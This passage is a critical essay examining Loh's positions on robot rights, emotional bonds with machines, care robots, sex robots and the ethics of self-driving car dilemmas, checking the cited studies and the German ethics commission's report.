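Loh also makes a more modest argument, which these objections do not refute. It starts from Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. We cannot directly experience what another being experiences, so we infer that other people have minds because they look and behave much as we do. This inference fails for any being that looks or behaves differently. Vincent Müller, in *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), rejects the relational turn as "unmotivated" but concedes that our limited knowledge of the moral status of others is a real problem.

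This is a good reason to hesitate before denying that a being can suffer, but it doesn't support the claim that no being has capacities on its own. Caution only makes sense if there is a fact about the other being that we might get wrong.

### Simulated capacities and shared ones

In the same podcast Loh accepts the weak AI thesis, "if anything". The thesis is that machines can simulate mental capacities, and Loh adds that simulation is *sufficient*. As Loh understands it, the weak thesis only requires observers to interpret what a machine does, whereas the strong thesis is a claim about what the machine really is. Loh thinks machines can already simulate empathy, intelligence, autonomy and responsibility, and perhaps consciousness.

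Whether simulation is sufficient depends on the purpose. Simulated sympathy may be enough to get a patient to accept help from a robot, but simulated pain does not make it cruel to switch the robot off.

This thesis is also hard to combine with the relational approach. Simulating empathy means acting as if one had it when one does not, so the term only makes sense if someone really has empathy. If humans do not have empathy by themselves either, the robot lacks nothing that a human has, and it is unclear what it is simulating.

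Loh could reply that the weak AI thesis and the relational approach both avoid claims about the inner nature of things. This is true of the weak thesis, but the relational approach says that consciousness arises only in interaction and belongs to the whole, which is a claim about what consciousness is. That claim is as ambitious as the strong AI thesis and probably harder to test. The two views would fit together if Loh instead treated the relational approach as a method of looking at interactions first. However, the question of whether robots can act morally would then have an ordinary answer again, and "not at the moment" would be a better one than "jein" ("yes and no").

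### Looking inside, and handing over power

Bareis told Loh in the podcast that posthumanists seem to look only at the relations between things and no longer at the things themselves. He asked how anyone could then tell humans from machines, and why blurring that boundary was desirable. Loh agreed that critical posthumanists start from the outside, with how things affect us, because they distrust speculation about essences. But Loh denied wanting to abolish the categories altogether, saying that people may go on calling themselves human, just as they may call themselves women or men, as long as it is also all right not to.

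This reply wrongly treats any examination of a machine's internals as speculation about its essence. An engineer can check, without any metaphysics, whether damage to a robot's arm changes anything beyond an entry in a log file. Robots are easier to understand than bats partly because people designed and documented them, though the neural networks in some robots are difficult to interpret. Loh told Wendland that we should ask of each robot how far its autonomy goes and what happens to its data, and answering those questions also requires looking inside.

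Bareis's review shows a problem with judging machines by behaviour alone. Loh's minimum conditions for responsibility are the abilities to communicate, act autonomously and judge. Bareis objects that ordinary algorithms easily meet these conditions, since they turn inputs into outputs, choose among possible steps and, if they learn, score their own results. The objection has become more pressing since 2020 because language models can now also give fluent reasons for what they did. Those reasons may not be what produced the output, and behaviour alone may not reveal whether they are.

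Inclusive thinkers avoid this problem by refusing to ascribe responsibility to any single being. Bareis asks whether we can give up the difference between humans and robots without also relativising humans and their responsibility. He still recommends the book, especially to readers who disagree with it.

Wendland was more worried about power. He said people already leave decisions to machines, and that he likes his car's lane-keeping assistant except at one place on the A5 motorway, where it always tries to pull him down the exit and he has to steer against it. He asked whether society might end up unable to decide for itself if we grant machines more power and responsibility. Loh said yes, if we do it wrong, and added that the end state of critical posthumanism is probably far off and that its supporters, unlike transhumanists, do not ignore the steps in between.

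This answer addresses when the danger might come, but not how to avoid it. A more reassuring answer would have been that we can protect a being without letting it decide, just as we protect horses without giving them the vote. But that answer relies on the distinction between moral patients and moral agents, which the inclusive approaches call into question.

### "Fifty to seventy years"

At the end of the podcast, Loh hopes that a better society, a "realistic utopia" that many people would have to work for, will come about in the next fifty to seventy years. Out of context, this can be mistaken for a forecast of conscious machines, because Wendland had just mentioned self-aware AI and asked how long it would still take. Loh had declined to make such a forecast a few minutes earlier, and the next sentences in the transcript by Wendland and colleagues show that the hope is about society.

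Earlier in the conversation, Loh had said that in this society it may no longer matter much whether someone calls themselves a human, a machine, a plant or an animal. Loh compared this with gender, saying that people should be able to go without a gender label and face no moral or legal consequences. Applying the comparison to robots would go much further than Darling's proposal, because the law could no longer treat humans and machines differently, but Loh did not draw that conclusion.

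Loh does not seem to have commented publicly on robot rights since then, under either name. The subject is still close to Loh's work, as the research fields on H-BRS's *Department of Social Policy and Social Security Studies* page include robot ethics and a "critical posthumanist ethics".

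## Emotional bonds with machines and the duties of developers

In a 2018 interview for the Austrian daily Kurier (futurezone), Loh called for an end to the neutrality thesis, the view that technology carries no values and only its use can be good or bad. In March 2020 they told nic.at that technology is never neutral because it is a product of human action, and no human action is neutral.

In a May 2021 conversation published in *Das Humane oder Posthumane in der Psychologie* (Loh and Sichler 2022), Loh supports the first premise by arguing that people always act for reasons, so their actions always involve a judgement of value. This is plausible if "value" includes the value of scratching an itch, but few value judgements in that broad sense are moral ones.

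The step from action to product is weaker, because a product does not automatically take on the values of the action that made it. Two people can knit the same scarf, one as a present and the other to annoy a rival, and nobody could tell from the scarves which was which.

Loh's examples are more convincing than the argument. Oliver Bendel, a researcher in machine ethics, designed a robot vacuum cleaner that stops when it detects something like a ladybird, but does not stop for spiders. It may therefore kill a spider that its owner would have spared. Someone with a broom can sweep around a spider, but someone who is at work while the robot cleans cannot. The designer has made part of the user's choice in advance, which is enough to refute the neutrality thesis, even though the owner still decides whether to switch the robot on.

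Loh's other example is the many assistants with female voices. Loh thinks we can learn a lot about society's values from them. Even if manufacturers choose these voices because customers prefer them, the product follows the customers' values and so isn't neutral. The voices may also strengthen the stereotype in people who hear them every day, but that is an empirical question, and Loh gave nic.at no evidence on it.

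Loh's remarks on autonomy are more useful to developers deciding which products to worry about than the phrase "never neutral" from the same interview, which applies to paper clips too. The more a machine does without direct control, the more its makers have to decide for its users. A machine gun raises many ethical questions, but a person has to aim it. With a military robot that identifies targets, somebody must decide beforehand how it will tell enemies from everyone else.

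### Bonds with objects

The makers of social robots also influence how attached people become to them. Loh has repeatedly defended such attachments. *Ich und es* discusses Aaron Chervenak, who married his iPhone in Las Vegas in 2016, and a woman in Berlin who has had a relationship with a model Boeing since 2014. Loh sees these relationships as striking examples of an ability everyone has, since people also name their cars, play the violin to houseplants and keep a comfort blanket for decades. Most people laugh at these relationships or call them sick, but Loh told Sichler that it is arrogant to say that such people have a screw loose. In the podcast with Wendland and colleagues, Loh even says that anyone who has not fallen in love with their vacuum cleaner, Loh included, is missing something.

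In the magazine article, Loh proposes a definition by which the better something answers a person's needs, the more that person can have a relationship with it, including friendship. Loh adds that each person decides what counts as a good answer. The definition is an alternative to that of Aristotle, who ruled out friendship with things that have no soul.

This definition makes friendship very one-sided. Whisky can meet a lonely man's needs every evening without being his friend. We usually expect friends to care about each other's needs, and a robot dog has none. The definition also fits poorly with the relational approach, because it starts with an individual who already has needs, while the relational approach puts relationships before the beings in them.

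One of Loh's examples shows the risk. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, the student Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, not knowing she is a wooden automaton. Loh asks who could judge whether his affection is worth less than affection for another being. But Loh says only that Olimpia meets his needs "at first", and in the story Nathanael goes mad when he discovers what she is.

None of this justifies mocking people who love objects, but it leaves open which attachments are good for them. When the Kurier asked where the limit was, Loh did not name one and talked instead about pets, plants and shouting at computers.

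### AIBO and the living dog

In both the Kurier and the magazine article, Loh cites a 2007 study by William Banks, in which old people formed much the same bond with Sony's robot dog AIBO as with a living dog. The published article is dated March 2008, and its first author is Marian Banks. *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) tested whether AIBO and a living dog could relieve loneliness.

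According to a news report in Dawn, researchers divided 38 residents of three care homes in St Louis into three groups. One group had weekly half-hour visits from Sparky, a trained therapy dog, another had the same visits from the robot dog AIBO, and the third had neither. Residents answered questions about loneliness at the start and near the end of the eight-week study. Both visited groups became less lonely compared with the third, and did not differ significantly from each other.

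The researchers also measured attachment with a modified questionnaire for pet owners. A review, *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness*, lists these mean scores:

| Part of the questionnaire | AIBO (12 residents) | Living dog (13 residents) |
|---|---|---|
| General attachment | 23.1 | 25.5 |
| Pet as a substitute for people | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Animal rights | 10.3 | 12.6 |

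AIBO scored lower on all three, though Banks and colleagues found a significant difference only for animal rights. With a dozen people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference in attachment, so "much the same bond" is a generous summary.

The third group had no visits, so the experiment cannot show whether a weekly half hour with a stuffed toy would have worked as well. The researchers also admitted only residents who did well on a test of mental functioning, so the result does not carry over to people with dementia, whom Loh mentions next in connection with the robot seal Paro. Reviewers disagree about the study's design. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* lists 42 residents in a single home and no randomisation, while *Trends and Effectiveness* describes a randomised trial with 38 residents.

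Another review, *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, combines the AIBO results with those of a study of Paro. Each study found a significant drop in loneliness, but the pooled effect was −0.51 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.24 to 0.22. The interval includes zero, so the pooled result is compatible with a large benefit or none.

In the magazine article, Loh argues that when old people are lonely and care workers are exploited, it is perfidious to oppose assistance robots out of fear that people will stop forming relationships with each other. Loh then asks readers when they last visited their great-aunt in her care home. The question is fair, but people who visit regularly can have the same fear. The AIBO study cannot show whether the fear is justified, because nobody measured whether relatives or staff spent less time with residents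 who had a robot.

### Simulated feelings

In the podcast, Jascha Bareis challenged Loh on different grounds, arguing that robots smile, talk about pain and say they are sad but only calculate. He said he would feel betrayed by a person who only pretended to love him. He asked what place such imitations of feeling should have in society, and whether people in care homes should at least be told about them.

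Loh replied that the answer depends on the robot and the context. Actors probably don't feel the emotions they show on stage, and audiences value the performance. In care, a robot may have to wash someone or lift them onto the toilet, and it cannot do this properly if the person finds it creepy or disgusting. Simulated feelings help people accept the robot. Loh contrasted this with Kate Darling's example of a robot that searches for mines. Soldiers who had grown fond of it might be shocked or grieve when it blew up, and fail at their own task.

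The comparison with actors supports Bareis more than Loh. A theatre audience knows that the actor playing Hamlet is not really dying. If that knowledge makes the pretence harmless, care-home residents should have it too. Loh did not answer this part of the question. Telling them once may not be enough, since someone with dementia may not remember it.

Loh judges both the care robot and the mine robot by whether an emotional bond helps with the job, but this does not address deception, because a lie can also help with a job. The harm to the soldiers can also happen in a care home, where a resident may grieve when the manufacturer stops supporting a robot or the home returns it. Loh mentions in passing that design can also create a bond, which would be less deceptive. A patient could accept a robot with a soft surface and a pleasant voice without being told that it likes her.

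Toni Loh and Loh's partner, the philosopher Wulf Loh, discuss the objection at greater length in their introduction to the essay collection *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2022). They cite the view of Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, that "simulated love is never love". They suggest this could mean that a person makes a moral mistake by replacing human relationships, which are part of a good life, with an illusion. By contrast, Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel treat the tendency to see machines as human-like as a useful tool, and Darling welcomes it where it helps the machine to function.

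The introduction describes care robots as support for people in exhausting jobs and says that Paro, unlike an animal, cannot be hurt by accident. But it also includes the view of Imke von Maur, who rejects robots meant to reduce loneliness because people who get used to them may stop expecting real care. Loh had called a similar worry perfidious. The introduction treats the objection better, though this need not mean that Loh changed their mind, since an introduction has to present its contributors' views fairly.

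### Stereotypes and sex robots

The Kurier interview appeared on International Women's Day, and the interviewer, Barbara Wimmer, asked whether sex robots and feminism were compatible. Loh said that sex robots definitely reproduce clichés and stereotypes, but that this was no objection to sex robots. Loh did not explain why, but the rest of the interview suggests that Loh sees the stereotypes as a fault of particular robots rather than of sex robots in general. Loh wants to judge sex robots case by case, like other relationships, and thinks that a more varied group of engineers would build different ones.

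This is an argument against banning the whole category, but it does not excuse the robots on sale. Loh and Loh write that these robots often uphold "highly questionable gender stereotypes" and confirm patriarchal power structures. Their main example is Roxxxy, launched in 2010 with a choice of five programmed personalities.

Another objection concerns how people use the robots. Loh told the Kurier that some people like machines because they can act out fantasies of control and submission on them without restraint. If Darling is right that cruelty to lifelike robots can carry over to people, such use is a concern even when the robot is free of stereotypes. Loh has reported Darling's argument several times but did not apply it here.

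### Infinite worth and the programmed path

Someone must also decide in advance what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid hitting a person. Loh's rule that the car must keep to its programmed path does not follow from the infinite worth of each person.

Suppose the car will kill ten people if it stays on its programmed path and two if it swerves. If each life is worth ∞, the losses are equal, because 10 × ∞ = ∞ and 2 × ∞ = ∞. Staying on the path, swerving and tossing a coin would then be equally good, so there is no reason to favour the programmed path. In 2017, Loh cited the philosopher John Taurek for the claim that suffering does not add up across people. Taurek himself recommended tossing a coin, because it gives everyone an equal chance.

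Indifference alone doesn't justify keeping to the programmed path, so Loh needs another premise. Predictability is a good reason, though unrelated to infinite worth, because pedestrians and other drivers can react more easily to a car that always brakes in its lane. It is a better candidate than the premise that steering a danger towards someone is worse than letting it run its course, since the car kills somebody either way and its programmers chose the rule long before.

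Taking infinite worth literally also makes any risk of death as bad as certain death, since a 1% risk of killing someone has an expected loss of 0.01 × ∞ = ∞. In Loh's book, the car should brake as hard as it can, presumably to make a death less likely, but by this arithmetic a smaller risk is no better than a larger one. Or suppose the car is about to hit two people standing side by side and could steer slightly to hit only one. Steering would save one person and leave nobody worse off, but under the rule the car would still hit both. Dignity is more plausibly a limit on how we may treat people, such as a ban on sacrificing a bystander, than a very large number.

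Loh had held nearly the opposite view in the 2017 article. There it seemed "simply wrong" for manufacturers to build in a standard reaction, because this would interfere with the driver's autonomy. Drivers would fill in a moral profile beforehand, perhaps with a questionnaire, and the car would read it from an electronic key or a phone. The driver would remain responsible for the car's moral decisions even when not driving. The obvious problem is that many drivers would choose to save themselves.

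### What the ethics commission said

Loh told nic.at that Germany set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2015, and that two years later the commission ruled out decisions based on criteria such as gender, age or number. The commission's report, *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (federal transport ministry, 2017), gives a later start, with the first meeting on 30 September 2016 and the report following in June 2017.

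The word "number" matters more than the small slip in the date. The commission did forbid choosing between people by personal characteristics and offsetting victims against each other, but in the same rule it said that programming cars in general to reduce the number of people injured "can be justifiable". It also forbade people who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice those who do not, which would rule out some of the moral profiles Loh proposed in 2017.

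Loh also said that the commission had not explained how the car should behave. This is true of choices between one life and another, which the commission thought nobody could standardise or program beyond ethical doubt. But it did give other instructions, such as accepting damage to property or harm to animals to avoid injuring people. In its response, the German government promised binding rules for unavoidable accidents and more research on the dilemmas (Bundesregierung, 2017).

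Despite the dilemmas, the commission would allow driverless cars if they cause less harm than human drivers, even if some risk remains, and said that introducing them could then be an ethical duty. Loh, by contrast, doubted that cars would reach level five, the highest level of automation. The doubt was moral, since Loh had already told the Wiener Journal in 2018 that self-driving cars were technically feasible.

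Events have not supported it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Its cars are level four because they are restricted to certain areas, whereas level five cars must cope with every kind of road and all conditions. But Loh described level five to nic.at as a car in which you enter the destination and can no longer intervene, and Waymo's passengers now travel in much that way within those areas. The service started without anyone having solved the dilemma, probably because, as Loh said in 2017, a car that obeys the traffic rules will rarely face one.

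### What Loh demands

Loh's demands are scattered over several interviews:

| Demand | Addressed to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics training for those who program self-driving cars | IT departments | Loh, 2017 |
| Compulsory ethics training before products go on sale | Roboticists | futurezone, 2018 |
| A more varied group of people in engineering | Education | futurezone, 2018 |
| Lessons on the moral side of technology | Schools and engineering courses | nic.at, 2020 |
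| Ethics committees for specific issues | Not specified | nic.at, 2020 |
| As many different kinds of people as possible on the staff | Robot manufacturers | Wendland and colleagues, 2020 |
| An absolute limit where robots discriminate against people or stir up hatred | Not specified | Wendland and colleagues, 2020 |

Compulsory training is the strongest demand, since a roboticist who skipped it could not sell anything. It would help developers notice things they overlook, such as the spider, but it would help less when they see the problem and disagree about the answer. Even Loh, an expert on responsibility, moved from moral profiles to a fixed path within about two years.

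Diverse teams are also limited in what they can change. A mixed team may notice sooner that all of a company's voice assistants sound like young women, but that will not change much if the sales department wants that voice. Loh told nic.at that existing ethics committees were far too general. Specialisation alone is not enough, however, since the commission on driving had a specific subject and still left its hardest question open.

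The absolute limit is less strict than it sounds. Loh says that existing robots already cross it, but asks again for more diversity instead of calling for their withdrawal. More diversity would be "a first check" on discrimination and might not prevent it completely. The limit is also in tension with the remark about sex robots. If a robot's stereotypes amount to discrimination against women, then by Loh's own standard they are a decisive objection to that robot, though not to every possible sex robot.

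### Who has these duties?

Most of these demands assume that particular people have to act. That is harder to say under the relational approach, in which nobody is responsible alone. In the conversation Loh and Sichler published, Loh adds that we decide only in retrospect which of those involved to call the ones who acted.

A duty to take a course before selling a robot has to apply to a particular person or firm before anything has happened. Responsibility also has to fall on a particular person or firm after something goes wrong. If a care robot drops a patient, her family will want to know who will pay, and "the whole arrangement" does not answer that question.

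Loh sees the difficulty and says that in everyday life we sometimes have to hold on to the idea of acting subjects. But those cases would have to include contracts, liability, professional training and nearly everything else Loh asks of developers.

Loh's older idea of a responsibility network, adopted from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser, fits the demands much better. In the 2017 article, everyone involved in an event bears responsibility to the extent that they have the necessary abilities. Responsibility for road traffic as a whole is too large for any one person, so it divides into smaller tasks. The manufacturer is responsible for making sure the car works properly, and others are responsible for the roads or the rules. The car is too weak an agent to bear responsibility, but others can be responsible for it. In the case of the patient who fell, the manufacturer might be responsible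 for the robot's grip, the home for its maintenance and the nurse for its settings.

This network divides responsibility according to individuals' abilities, which conflicts with the relational approach. Loh can still keep that approach as a warning against blaming a single programmer for a product that hundreds of people shaped. The ethics commission drew a similar conclusion without a theory of relations when it said that responsibility moves from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the authorities who make the rules. On that view, training individual developers matters less than what their employers and the law require of them. This fits the podcast, where Loh asks of every robot who decides what it does, who is in charge and who has the power.
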